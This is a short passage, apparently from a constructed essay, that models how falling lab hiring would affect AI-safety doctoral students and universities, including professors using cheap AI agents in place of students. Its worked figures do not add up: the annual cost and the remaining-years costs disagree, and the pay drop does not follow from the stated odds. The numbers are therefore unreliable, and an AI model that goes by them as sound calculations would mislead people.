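If lab hiring fell, students partway through a doctorate would have to decide whether to continue. In the basic model, a doctorate costs a student the equivalent of $30,000 a year over her career. If her chance of a lab job falls from 20 to 10 per cent, her expected pay as a researcher drops from $140,000 to $120,000. With two years left, finishing costs her another $12,000, leaving $108,000, slightly less than the $110,000 she could earn in software. With one year left, finishing costs $6,000, leaving $114,000, so she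 should stay. On money alone, students in the early years of the doctorate would be the first to leave.

Universities would do worst if labs stopped hiring junior researchers but kept hiring professors. Students would lose much of their financial reason to train in AI safety, and the remaining supervisors would still get lab offers. Some students might train anyway in the hope of a senior lab job ten years later, but that is a long wait, and agents may have made the job unnecessary by then. The professors who stayed would also have a reason to use agents instead of taking on students. At $4 an hour, 2,000 hours of an agent's time costs $8,000, a fifth of a doctoral stipend. A professor short of grant money could get more experiments from agents than from another student, but she would then train fewer people who could later lead research groups.
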